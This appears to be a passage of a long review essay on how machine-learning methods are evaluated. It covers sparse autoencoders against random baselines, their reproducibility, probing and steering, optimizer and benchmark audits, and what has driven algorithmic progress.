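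Three seeds are also too few to show that two SAEs are equally good. For probing with one latent, the 95% confidence interval for the trained SAE's lead over the frozen-decoder SAE runs from about −2.5 to +8 points. Across two language models, three layers and two SAE variants, the trained SAE was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing. With five latents, its average was 2.6 to 7.1 points higher than the best baseline's in all six settings.

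"Match" is therefore too strong a word, but the study shows that a high score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has learned meaningful concepts. Korznikov and colleagues describe their result as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves. They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new SAE variant and reporting the gap on each test.

### How random is a soft-frozen decoder?

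A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still contain a lot of learned information. If $r$ is the random starting direction, the final direction can be

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $r$. Training can choose $u$ freely, so the latent can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a concept that its starting direction had nothing to do with. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The learned part is almost 30 times as large.

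Korznikov and colleagues defend the baseline by calculating that a given concept's direction has less than a $10^{-315}$ chance of lying within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 starting directions. So it is unlikely that any latent points almost exactly at the concept, but a latent may not need to do so to be useful for editing.

Nobody seems to have published a critique of the study, but its own figures can be used to test this point. The editing score was 0.56 with random directions and 0.72 with the fully trained SAE. When the directions could move away from their random starting points, the score rose to 0.68 at a minimum cosine similarity of 0.95, 0.71 at 0.90 and 0.73 at 0.80. At 0.95, the learned part of a unit-length direction has a length of only 0.31, yet the score rose by three-quarters of the difference between random directions and the fully trained SAE. The differences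 between the last few scores are within the noise, but the jump from 0.56 is hard to explain by chance. The soft-frozen decoder therefore seems to succeed because a little learning is enough for this test, although random directions alone are not.

The team suspects that ordinary SAEs also learn little more than this. One JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training, compared with 86% at the end. At the 5% point, most of its directions were still close to where they had started, but this doesn't show how far they moved during the rest of training.

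### A synthetic test with a different winner

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial activations with known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at a time, and each SAE had the correct number of latents and the correct L0. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% of the features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all among the most common. All four variants still explained about 71% of the variance. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK closely matched only 3 of the 3,200.

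In SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka was the best of the five variants. Its failure in Korznikov and colleagues' test contradicts that result. TopK's success does not, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not include TopK in their comparison. Differences in the data may explain part of the disagreement. Korznikov and colleagues made their features independent, without the hierarchies that suit Matryoshka, and their space was more crowded. With $k$ active features in $n$ dimensions, overlaps between random directions add noise of roughly $\sqrt{k/n}$ to a signal of 1, which gives 0.45 in their test and 0.21 in SynthSAEBench.

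However, Korznikov and colleagues also ran their SAEs on SynthSAEBench's data. With an L0 of 20, the average cosine between the true features and their closest latents was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. Matryoshka had previously come first on this data, so the conflicting results are more likely due to how the teams trained their SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted JumpReLU's settings to the data and gave Matryoshka an extra loss to revive unused latents. Korznikov and colleagues don't describe tuning the learning rate separately for each variant.

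The gap between TopK and BatchTopK is especially suspicious. These designs differ only in whether the limit on active latents applies to each input or to a whole batch. The number of active features in the artificial data varies between examples, which should, if anything, favor BatchTopK. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found the two almost indistinguishable on real activations from GPT-2. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its stricter limit, but poor training of BatchTopK could also explain the gap. Retuning the three weaker variants would help settle this.

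### Do the same latents return with another seed?

A direction that reflects something in the language model should reappear when researchers train a second SAE from a different random seed, while a random direction almost never will. But in 2025, Paulo and Belrose reported that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds learn substantially different latents.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured this for individual latents. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order and changed only the random starting values. For each latent $i$ in one SAE, they counted the number $X_i$ of other SAEs that contained a latent with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it, and calculated

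$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{X_i}{95}.$$

About 52% of the latents were *stable*, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were *unstable*, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

This is good evidence that ordinary SAEs learn more than the soft-frozen decoder could. If two soft-frozen latents started from unrelated directions and both moved as far as they could toward the same concept, their cosine would be about $0.6^2 = 0.36$, far below the threshold of 0.7. The stable latents in GPT-2 must therefore have moved much further from their starting points than the soft-frozen decoder allows. The two studies used different language models, so this might not hold to the same extent for Gemma-2-2B.

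Gerasimov and colleagues also repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stable latents disappeared, but automated interpretability scores could still be high. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that, for Pythia models of many sizes, SAEs trained on random models had interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs trained on real models in many settings. Checking whether latents reappear can therefore detect a failure that the usual scores do not detect.

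The unstable latents often responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, so they were not pure noise. Switching them off damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than switching off a quarter as many stable ones. Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared in other runs, but together they covered nearly the same subspace (a lower-dimensional part of the activation space) in every run, just as two maps of one field can use differently rotated axes.

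To check whether this could produce unstable latents, the team built a small artificial example with 100 features. The first 80 pointed in general directions, while the last 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds found the first 80 almost every time, but a latent for one of the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time. Locatello and colleagues' proof about disentanglement relies on a similar ambiguity. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that other causes may also contribute in real models.

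More training did not eliminate unstable latents, whose share leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The original ReLU design was the most reproducible variant, with only 0.3% unstable latents at an L0 of 62. But it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK at an L0 of 64, and it came last for reconstruction in SAEBench.

Features can also be reproducible without being meaningful. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, gives the same directions every time, but those directions often match no recognizable concept.

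### Detecting known concepts

Even a reproducible latent has little practical use if a simpler method does the job better. The most thorough comparison tests *probes*, which are classifiers that detect a concept from a language model's activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines or happy tweets, and used activations from Gemma-2-9B. An ordinary probe uses the activations directly, whereas their SAE probes used only the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes.

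They asked whether researchers would benefit from adding SAE probes to their existing methods. For each task, they tuned five ordinary methods, from logistic regression to small neural networks, trying ten settings for each. They chose the best method by its validation score and recorded its AUC on the test set. They then repeated the selection with SAE probes among the candidates.

With up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The team had expected SAEs to help more under difficult conditions, because a few meaningful latents should be harder to overfit. But adding SAE probes brought no average improvement when training data was scarce (as few as two examples) or when classes were imbalanced (with one class making up as little as 5% of the data).

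In two other experiments, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. In one, they randomly mislabeled up to half of the training examples. In the other, they changed the test data, for example by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression did better on average in both.

The set-up was not biased against SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues used test scores in a preliminary comparison to decide which SAEs to include, which gave the SAE probes a small advantage. Two of the team, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, had also helped invent several SAE variants. The team says in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline. Auditors of recommender systems and optimizers had the same experience.

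Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in March 2025 on a task of practical importance, recognizing when a user wants help with something harmful. They trained probes to do this and tested them on new kinds of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They also made harmless requests look harmful, for example by asking the model only to put a harmful text into capital letters.

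An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe with a single SAE latent could not fit the training data. One with about 20 latents fitted it and did well on similar test data, but was distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the reconstructions lack some relevant information. Partly because of these results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority, though it still considers SAEs useful for some purposes.

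Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that these experiments do not test the main claims about SAEs. Even a perfect SAE might not produce better probes, because a classifier that uses only a few understandable concepts does not necessarily generalize better than one that uses everything. Marks therefore sees the results as evidence against the general idea that interpretability helps with classification. Marks thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents, for example by removing those irrelevant to the task.

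A member of the DeepMind team replied that researchers do care about harmful intent, and that the size of the gap suggests the SAE had not found the right concepts. The original objection is strongest where SAE probes perform almost as well as ordinary probes, as in many of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks. It is a weaker explanation of why a linear probe loses accuracy when it is applied to an SAE's reconstruction.

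### Steering a model's output

Researchers can also use SAEs to change what a language model writes. In a famous demonstration, Anthropic researchers increased the activation of latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, and Claude began to mention the bridge in its answers. They did not compare this with simply asking Claude to talk about the bridge.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made such comparisons. Each method has to bring a given concept into the answers to ordinary instructions. A language model then rates every answer from 0 to 2 for fluency ($f$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for including the concept ($c$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

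$$\frac{3}{1/f + 1/i + 1/c}.$$

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0, so a method cannot succeed by repeating the concept in broken English.

Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning, and SAEs were not competitive. They were also not competitive at detecting concepts, where one of the best methods was also one of the simplest. It takes the average activation for texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the result as the concept's direction.

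One weakness of the comparison is that it relied on existing latent labels written by a language model. A latent with the wrong label will steer toward the wrong concept. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, therefore relabeled the latents of SAEs for Gemma-2-9B. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users had added tags such as "baseball", and looked for latents active mostly on posts with a particular tag. They filtered the latents with a score from Arad and colleagues (2025) that estimates how well a latent can steer, and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. They chose a steering strength for each latent, whereas Wu and colleagues had used one strength for all. They tuned the procedure on seven forums and one layer, and reserved four forums and a second layer for testing.

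On several forums, SAEs now scored about as high as LoRA fine-tuning had in AxBench. Prompting was still better, despite the paper's subtitle claim that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. The SAEs came close to prompting on the rating for including the concept, so most of the remaining gap must come from fluency and following instructions, which fits Jørgensen and Hansen's description of steering as "controlled damage".

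The comparison with LoRA is weak because LoRA was scored on the original AxBench concepts and the SAEs on new ones. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts, which suggests that they were easier. Jørgensen and Hansen would have to run LoRA on the new concepts to show that SAEs match it. They also selected concepts for which a good latent existed. Their result shows that well-chosen latents can steer a model, but there may be no suitable latent for the concept a user wants.

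Leaving out the filter from Arad and colleagues made little difference, so labels seem to matter more. Results were also similar for SAEs with high and low L0. The SAE was under-tuned here, not the baseline, so bad labels and a shared steering strength may explain part of the SAE's poor result in AxBench.

### Discovering unknown concepts

In probing and steering tests, researchers already know which concept they want, so supervised methods can learn from labeled examples, while an SAE learns its dictionary without any. Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to detecting known ones. Smith and colleagues had one such success when their SAE probes revealed that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with a bracket. A probe could therefore have told the prompts apart without recognizing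 harmful intent. The team corrected the data before the main experiment, which also helped the ordinary probes.

But SAEs should be compared with baselines when they are used for discovery, too. Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary probes could also reveal such accidental differences. Marks adds that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs in an exercise where researchers looked for a language model's hidden goal, and that deleting gendered words worked well in a task about removing gender bias from a classifier of professions. Marks still thinks SAEs have an advantage in principle when an unwanted concept is known but nobody has labeled examples that isolate it. In an online reply, a commenter doubted that this problem would arise in practice, because researchers could put significant effort into creating such examples. Smith and colleagues expect SAEs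 to remain useful for investigating unexplained behavior.

Christopher Potts, who co-wrote AxBench, estimates in *Methodological disaster zone* (2026) that the computation for training Google's whole Gemma Scope collection of SAEs would cost $210,000 to $350,000, and points out that small supervised models are far cheaper. But the collection contains many SAEs that anyone can reuse, and a researcher who needs just one can train it for much less. Each SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained took about 12 hours on a single graphics processor.

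## Is a crowd of small variants wasted effort?

Most of the variants in the audited families did little or no better than a well-tuned older method. The work on them may still have been worthwhile, because some gains held up when re-tested, such as those of Muon and SOAP over AdamW, and nobody could have picked the winners in advance. Trying many small variants is worth the effort if small changes sometimes lead to large improvements and researchers can recognize those improvements.

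### What a crowd costs

*Descending through a Crowded Valley* says that "there are now enough optimizers", but it still recommends research on larger improvements, such as optimizers for particular kinds of problems or with a new structure. Muon fits that advice.

A crowd of variants also makes later comparisons harder. Schmidt and colleagues point out that even the inventor of a new optimizer can't be expected to test it against more than a hundred others. Each inventor therefore picks a few to compare against, which makes the results of different papers hard to combine.

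False gains also lead to false explanations, because papers usually explain why their methods work better. In metric learning, one theory explained why the triplet loss should beat the contrastive loss. Musgrave and colleagues found the reverse, though another audit disagreed with them. Without a fair comparison, a published gain for the triplet loss would have been poor evidence for the theory.

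Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, blame this partly on reviewers, who reward technical novelty. Authors then emphasize a new architecture even if the gain came from tuning, or combine several changes without testing each one separately. Even a real gain can come with a doubtful explanation. The inventors of batch normalization said it works by reducing "internal covariate shift", but never specified how to measure this shift. Later research suggested the explanation might be wrong, but by then another paper had presented it as well known.

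Selection creates a further problem, because the method at the top of a results table is more likely than the others to have been lucky. Economists call the similar effect in auctions the *winner's curse*: when an item's value is uncertain, the winner is often the bidder who overestimated it the most. Suppose the record is 80%, but one point of that is luck, so the record holder's true accuracy is 79%. A new method with a true accuracy of 79.5% is better, but a fair test will usually make it look worse. Another method with a true accuracy of 79% will look like progress if luck adds more than one point to its score.

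### Puzzle-solving and selection

The philosopher Thomas Kuhn gave the best-known defense of incremental research. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that scientists spend most of their time on *normal science*. They accept a shared framework and solve puzzles within it, such as measuring a constant more precisely or extending a theory to a new case. This work also prepares the way for larger changes, because people need precise expectations to notice when something doesn't fit.

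Research on GANs resembles this in some ways. The puzzle was how to keep training stable, and after many attempts researchers found good ways to constrain the discriminator. But a puzzle has rules, and people can fail to solve it. In the 43 papers that Boulesteix and colleagues read, the new method never did worse than the existing ones. If comparisons are so loose that every proposal succeeds, researchers won't see the failures that could reveal a problem with the framework.

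Another defense is that variants give a field candidates from which to select real improvements. A loose first test of these candidates can be useful if a strict one follows. Suppose that 5 of 100 new variants are better than the baseline. The inventors' own tests show a gain for 80% of the good variants but also, because of unequal tuning, for 20% of the useless ones. Of the 23 claimed gains, only 4 are real. An audit of those 23 that also detects 80% of real gains, but passes only 5% of useless variants, would confirm about 3 real gains and 1 false one. The share of real gains would rise from 17% to 77%, and the auditors would have to test only 23 variants instead of 100.

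How many variants are worth trying depends on how the real gains are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution, the best of 100 variants is on average only about one standard deviation better than the best of 10, for ten times the work. A long search makes more sense if most changes do almost nothing but a few help a great deal, because the chance of finding one of those few rises almost in proportion to the number of attempts.

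### Do benchmark rankings hold up?

Between audits, researchers mostly use benchmark rankings to decide which methods to keep. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether years of competition had made these rankings unreliable. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then used them to test image classifiers from about a decade of research.

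Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Chance can't explain this, because the sampling error was only about one point. One possible cause was that researchers had adapted their models to the old test images. In that case, the newer models should have lost the most, since they came after more rounds of tuning. But the newer, more accurate models generally lost less. On CIFAR-10, the relationship was roughly

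$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.69 \times \text{old accuracy} - 72.7,$$

so a gain of one point on the old images meant a gain of 1.69 points on the new ones. On ImageNet, the factor was 1.11. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were probably slightly harder, and that adaptation to the old ones is an unlikely explanation.

The order of the models hardly changed, although some with similar accuracy swapped places. On ImageNet, the first-placed model had an accuracy of 82.9% and the fourth-placed one 82.5%. On the new images, both scored 72.2%, with the former first-placed model now third and the former fourth-placed model now first. The ranking was reliable for large differences in accuracy, but small variants often differ by only a few tenths of a point.

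New test images also cannot reveal an unfair comparison, because a badly tuned baseline will still do badly on them. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) provide stronger evidence in *ImageNot* because they retrained the models. They built a dataset as large as ImageNet but with different classes, using web images matched to classes by their captions, without human labelers. They then trained nine architectures from scratch, with an equal tuning budget for each. The final ranking was the same as on ImageNet, and the relative improvements were similar, although the best accuracy was only about 60% instead of 85%.

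This suggests that the main advances on ImageNet were real and not specific to that dataset. But Salaudeen and Hardt chose influential architectures that differed notably in design from earlier ones, so their result is much weaker evidence about the hundreds of smaller changes that other papers proposed.

A model that scores higher on ImageNet may also be no better in practice. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer*, tested pretrained models on six practical tasks, such as classifying satellite images or photos from wildlife cameras. On several tasks, higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently lead to better results. Data augmentation sometimes helped where a better architecture did not.

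Rankings of language models are less stable. Hardt gives two reasons: models may have seen different amounts of material similar to the test, and many benchmarks combine scores from unrelated tasks. Adding a weak model to a combined ranking can even change the order of the best ones. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) proposes addressing the first problem by fine-tuning every model on the same task-specific data before testing it. This compares what the models can learn instead of how well prepared they already were for the test, and it makes rankings from different benchmarks agree more closely.

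### A few large gains or many small ones?

Researchers can use language models to estimate how much small improvements add up to. Ho and colleagues calculated in 2024 that algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023 had reduced the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which changes were responsible.

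They first changed one component of a small Transformer at a time, such as the activation function, the normalization or the optimizer, and measured how much computation it needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes reduced the computation by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch from an LSTM to a Transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7. As in the search-engine papers that Armstrong and colleagues reviewed, improvements measured separately did not fully accumulate. Including published estimates for better data, tokenizers and mixture-of-experts models raised the total to only a factor of about 76.

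One possible explanation for the missing gains is that some improvements become more valuable with scale. Suppose that the part of the loss that training can remove is $aC^{-\alpha}$ with the old method and $bC^{-\beta}$ with the new one, where $C$ is the amount of computation. If $C'$ is the amount the new method needs to match the old one, then

$$\frac{C}{C'} = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}.$$

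If the two exponents are equal, the saving is the same at every scale. But if $\alpha = 0.06$ and $\beta = 0.09$, the saving grows with the cube root of $C$, so a thousand times more computation makes it ten times larger.

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers with about 2 to 29 million parameters. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformers to reach a high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one, so the Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. A Transformer without the tested improvements made since 2017 scaled almost exactly like a modern one, so those smaller changes seem to save about the same proportion of computation at any size.

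The other scale-dependent change concerned how to divide computation between a larger model and more training text. Influential advice from 2020 favored larger models, but a 2022 study, known as Chinchilla, recommended increasing both equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the effect of this change from published formulas. They then extended their results to the amount of computation typical of notable models in 2023:

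| Change | Reduction in computation | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla's division between model size and text | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6× | 12% |

The shares use logarithms, because successive savings multiply. The total is about 3,360×, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it.

The Chinchilla result corrected a measurement from 2020. Later researchers traced the error to using small models, choosing a poor setting for the start of training and failing to count some parameters. By these figures, checking an old result saved more computation than all the smaller changes in the table combined. However, Gundlach and colleagues caution that they don't know how many companies had followed the 2020 advice.

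### How secure are these figures?

Anson Ho, who co-wrote the 22,000× estimate, finds the argument plausible but not conclusive. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which discusses an earlier version of the study, he objects that the study extrapolates over five orders of magnitude of computation. Gundlach and colleagues report that the two large changes still account for most of the progress if the difference in exponents is 25% larger or smaller, although the exact factors could change. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* says there is good evidence that such changes are very important. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) goes further and treats it as conclusively shown that algorithmic progress has favored large scales, but experiments on such small models cannot show this conclusively.

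Another weakness is that the result depends heavily on how well LSTMs scale, and Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier research on this. They tuned the learning rate for both LSTMs and Transformers, but acknowledge that more extensive tuning might make LSTMs scale better. If so, part of the Transformer's 352× advantage would come from an under-tuned baseline, as in many of the audited papers.

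The amount of progress to be explained is also uncertain. Parker Whitfill has argued that a bias in the data may have inflated the original estimate about tenfold. The true figure would then be closer to 2,200×, which is less than Gundlach and colleagues' total. So although their total is within a factor of 6.5 of the original estimate, this only weakly supports their breakdown.

Better data may matter more than most changes to the model. Beren Millidge argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), but adds that new architectures and optimizers, including Muon, have begun to contribute more. To test the idea, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose a typical public training recipe and dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on combinations of the two. At their largest scale, the newest data reduced the computation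 needed for a given score on ten simple benchmarks by a factor of 12.0, while the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

The gains from data and recipes seem to overlap considerably, as the model changes in the other study did. If the gains were independent, their separate savings in computation should multiply to about 44×, but Patel and Han's figure for the joint improvement is 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. Patel and Han still describe the gains as mostly independent, because adding the separate effects explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. The figures depend on the benchmark and the limited tuning, and Patel and Han suspect that careful data filtering matters less for larger models.

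Both studies suggest that small changes to the model were a minor part of the total gain, but these changes can still save a lot of money. If a training run costs $100 million, a 2.6× saving would cut that to about $38 million for the same result. The studies also miss some benefits. Patel and Han argue that many changes mattered mainly because they made larger training runs possible, for example by preventing instability.

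Large improvements can also depend on small ones. The Transformer combined attention, residual connections and layer normalization, which researchers had all introduced in other kinds of networks. Attention, for example, began as an addition to recurrent translation models. A count that credits 72% of progress to the Transformer doesn't show how many earlier variants its inventors needed, or how many others led to no further progress.

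Finally, the apparent rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers, over which they have a constant 2× advantage. Researchers who keep comparing new methods with an old baseline can therefore report rapid progress long after the last useful change.

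### Do audits change what researchers do?

No one seems to have systematically counted how many papers in a field tuned their baselines or repeated their runs before and after an audit. The indirect evidence is mixed. In search-engine research, Yang and colleagues still found many weak results ten years after the warning by Armstrong and colleagues, although some of the papers they tabulated may predate it. Two studies in 2019 showed how strongly optimizer rankings depend on tuning, but Wen and colleagues found in 2025 that many later papers had copied AdamW's settings from GPT-3. In metric learning, some researchers adopted the stricter score and repeated runs, while others kept the old data splits.

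Audits have probably had more influence when others could reuse their methods. The inventors of one Muon variant tested it under the protocols of two optimizer audits. Gundlach and colleagues based their LSTM on the 2017 audit by Melis and colleagues, which had found that a single layer was competitive at a similar size. Reusing the audits' settings saved both groups work.

Lipton and Steinhardt wrote in 2018 that standards had improved greatly in some respects, such as reproducibility, but they also traced complaints like theirs back to 1976. They suggested that the field's rapid growth since 2012 had made the problem worse, because there were more papers for each experienced reviewer. This growth also makes the effect of an audit hard to measure, because even if everyone who reads the audit improves, a growing share of papers may come from people who haven't read it. New families can also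 repeat old mistakes, as early comparisons of sparse autoencoders did when they left out repeated seeds.

### What would help?

The proposed remedies differ in who does the work:

| Remedy | Main cost | Uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Shared tuned baselines | One large set of runs, then only the new method | Several public collections, but no count of their use |
| Competitions | Organizers test every entry on the same hardware | 18 entries in AlgoPerf's first round, 13 in a later one |
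| A conference track for refutations | Re-running experiments and reviewing the results | Some conferences already accept audits as ordinary papers |
| Stricter reviewing | A few more days of experiments for many papers | Unknown |

Shared baselines save the most computation. Schmidt and colleagues published all their runs so that inventors could compare new optimizers against them. Adding one more optimizer to the full comparison would take 3,584 runs instead of more than 57,000. But a baseline is useful only while people care about the same tasks, and these runs include no Transformers. Someone has to keep extending the baseline, which may be harder to fund than a new method.

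Competitions are fairer, because the organizers run every entry themselves. But 18 entries is a small number in a field with more than a hundred optimizers, and inventors who expect to lose have little reason to take part.

A track for refutations would address a different problem: researchers get little credit for showing that a method doesn't work. Lipton and Steinhardt argue that conferences should make room for critical papers, and they want more surveys that strip exaggerated claims from a field's results. A large refutation can get into a major conference without a special track, as the GAN audit did. A track would probably help most with smaller checks, such as retuning the baseline of one influential paper, which may be too modest for an ordinary submission. It would also need to accept confirmations, or it would add to the preference for audits that overturn a belief.

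Reviewers could act without any new institution by asking, as Lipton and Steinhardt suggest, whether they would have accepted a paper if its authors had done a worse job. Suppose one team tests three ideas separately and finds that only one helps. Another team combines the same three ideas, reports the same gain and doesn't investigate further. The first team has learned more, but its paper looks less impressive. A reviewer who asks this question would notice that the first team was being punished for its extra work.

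Stricter standards could also slow research down. Lipton and Steinhardt mention the 2012 paper on AlexNet, the network that started the deep-learning boom in image recognition. The paper combined several techniques without testing them separately, and some later turned out to be unnecessary. But the improvement was so large, and the experiments so expensive, that waiting for more tests might not have been worthwhile. Lipton and Steinhardt accept this objection for unusual ideas, but reply that the extra work often takes only a few days. The objection is weakest for small variants, because when a paper's only contribution is a gain of half a point, little is lost by waiting to see whether the gain is real.

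### When AI systems run the experiments

AI systems that can write code and run experiments make new variants easier to produce. Patel and Han cite a remark by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in training data look like ones automated researchers could find by simple testing. An agent could filter the data in many ways, train a small model on each version and keep the best. The same approach would work for loss functions and optimizers.

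Automation could also make audits easier. When code is missing, as it was for many of the neural recommenders, an AI system might be able to rebuild some of it from the papers. The original authors would still need to check that the rebuilt code was faithful.

However, automation doesn't remove the computation needed for training. With 20 tuning trials and 5 further seeds, every new variant adds 25 runs to an audit, whoever wrote the code. These runs take little computation when the models are small, but Gundlach and colleagues warn that a change can look modest at a small scale and become important only at a larger one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers the extreme case where better algorithms help only with enough computation to use them. Automated researchers could then discover algorithms much faster without AI systems improving as much. Ho considers such a bottleneck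 plausible but finds the evidence shaky.

Lucky results also become more common when variants are easy to try. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 variants once each, and all of them are exactly as good as the baseline. If the scores are normally distributed, the best one will on average be 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. With the variation between runs that Fregonara and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, that is about 0.8 points, as large as the gains many papers report. Rerunning the winner and the baseline 30 times each would show that the gain was luck, and would take only 6% as many runs as the search. If the agent used the same test data throughout the search, the reruns need data it has never used.
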